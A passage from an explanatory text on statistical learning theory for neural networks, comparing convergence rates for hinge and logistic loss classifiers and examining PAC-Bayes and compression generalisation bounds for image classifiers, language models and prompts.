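Setting this equal to ξ^(q+1) gives ξ = n^(−s/(s(q+2)+d)), and ξ^(q+1) is the rate in the theorem.

The networks in this theorem are much smaller than those in the random-label experiment. They have about n^(d/(s(q+2)+d)) nonzero weights. With d = 10, s = 1, q = 1 and n = 50,000, this is about 4,100, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million. The proof also requires the logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks to be much smaller than n. To fit all 2^n labellings, that logarithm would have to be at least about 0.7n, so for large n these networks cannot fit random labels. The theorem balances approximation and estimation error but does not explain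 why a network with far more weights than examples works.

It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum under a limit on the number of nonzero weights. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such training had received little study.

The rate is optimal up to logarithms if η is known only to be smooth, so a better algorithm would not help much. But for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072, and with s = q = 1 the exponent is only 2/3,075. Halving the bound would take more than 2^1,500 times as much data. Real networks learn much faster. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the error fell from 34% with 50 training images per class to 22% with 500 and 12% with 5,000, a rate of roughly n^(−0.2). Images must therefore have useful structure beyond smoothness.

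*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* assumes that η is built from several layers of functions, each a maximum or a smooth function of at most d* variables. When s is at least 1, the exponent is the theorem's with d replaced by d*. With d* = 4 and s = q = 1, the rate is n^(−2/7), so halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. Kim and colleagues instead weaken the dependence on d by assuming that few inputs lie near the boundary. They support this assumption with blends of cat and dog photographs, which look unrealistic when neither animal dominates.

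Most deep classifiers use the logistic loss, for which the guarantees are weaker. *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023) proves that the excess logistic risk falls like n^(−s/(s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and that this rate is optimal for smooth η. Converting this to a bound on excess classification risk with the ψ-transform takes the square root of the rate. With d = 10 and s = 1, the guaranteed rate for classification is therefore n^(−1/22), compared with n^(−1/12) for the hinge loss with no noise assumption.

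*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* concludes that the hinge loss still has significant advantages, though this again compares upper bounds. It also notes that low noise generally does not improve the logistic rate. The slow rate can therefore arise even when no inputs are ambiguous, so converting it with ψ may greatly overstate the classification error. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) proves that networks trained with the logistic loss reach the minimax classification rate, up to a logarithm, under a different assumption: η locally belongs to a Barron space, a class of functions that shallow networks approximate efficiently.

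Kim and colleagues compared the hinge and logistic losses on three image data sets at three sample sizes. The mean accuracies differed by less than one standard error in all nine comparisons. With 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images, for example, the hinge loss gave 87.6% and the logistic loss 87.9%.

### Numerical bounds for large models

Bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or weight norms are still vacuous at practical scale, according to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026). Many of the bounds that do better use PAC-Bayes theory. One chooses a probability distribution π₀ over networks before seeing the data, and training then produces another distribution π. In the form that *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, every π satisfies

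R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √((KL(π‖π₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Here R(π) is the average true error of networks drawn from π, and R̂(π) is their average training error. The KL divergence is large if π favours networks that were improbable under π₀. The bound therefore depends on which networks training produces, not on the size of F.

A network that can be stored in k bits can be given a probability of about 2^(−k) under π₀, which makes the KL term about 0.69k. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is below 0.1 only if k is at most about 1,430. The small Inception network takes 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A compression bound therefore requires a far shorter description, usually obtained by replacing the network with a simplified copy.

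*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures for deep learning, examines some of the tightest compression bounds for image classifiers. The compressed networks had a large training error, which made up most of the bound, although modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. The KL term barely changed with the sample size. When the KL term is constant, the bound's square-root term falls like n^(-1/2) whatever the network's actual learning curve. The bounds are still valid for the compressed networks, but they do not explain well why the original networks generalise.

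For language models, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a dictionary, about 10,000 to 25,000 of them, instead of the weights, which can number in the billions. The table gives its results in bits per token. The last column is the loss from treating every token as equally likely.

| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guess |
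|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds are only slightly better than guessing. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The measured loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to guessing among 165.

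These bounds are on a surrogate loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, and they imply nothing about how often the model's most likely token is wrong. When that token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2, so it adds at least one bit to the loss. The error rate is therefore at most the loss in bits, but this limit is useful only when the loss is below 1.

One can also bound the effect of a small change to a model instead of the whole model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) does this for the choice of prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving all 20-token prompts equal prior probability makes the KL term about 216. At 100 examples the square root is 1.05, which is vacuous for an error rate. If the prior π₀ gives more probability to natural-sounding prompts, and the chosen one has probability e^(−40), the square root drops to 0.48. *Non-vacuous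 Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about language models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

These results all bound the risk, not how far it exceeds the Bayes risk. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss exactly, so we can't tell how much of a measured loss of 6.43 bits a better model could remove.

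For an image classifier, a held-out test set gives a much tighter bound than any of these methods. The small Inception network misclassifies 14.25% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If nobody used those images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below 15.5% with 95% confidence. The Bayes risk cannot be negative, so the excess risk is also below 15.5%. This bound needs no assumption about the hypothesis class, but we cannot use it to predict how much another 50,000 training images would help.
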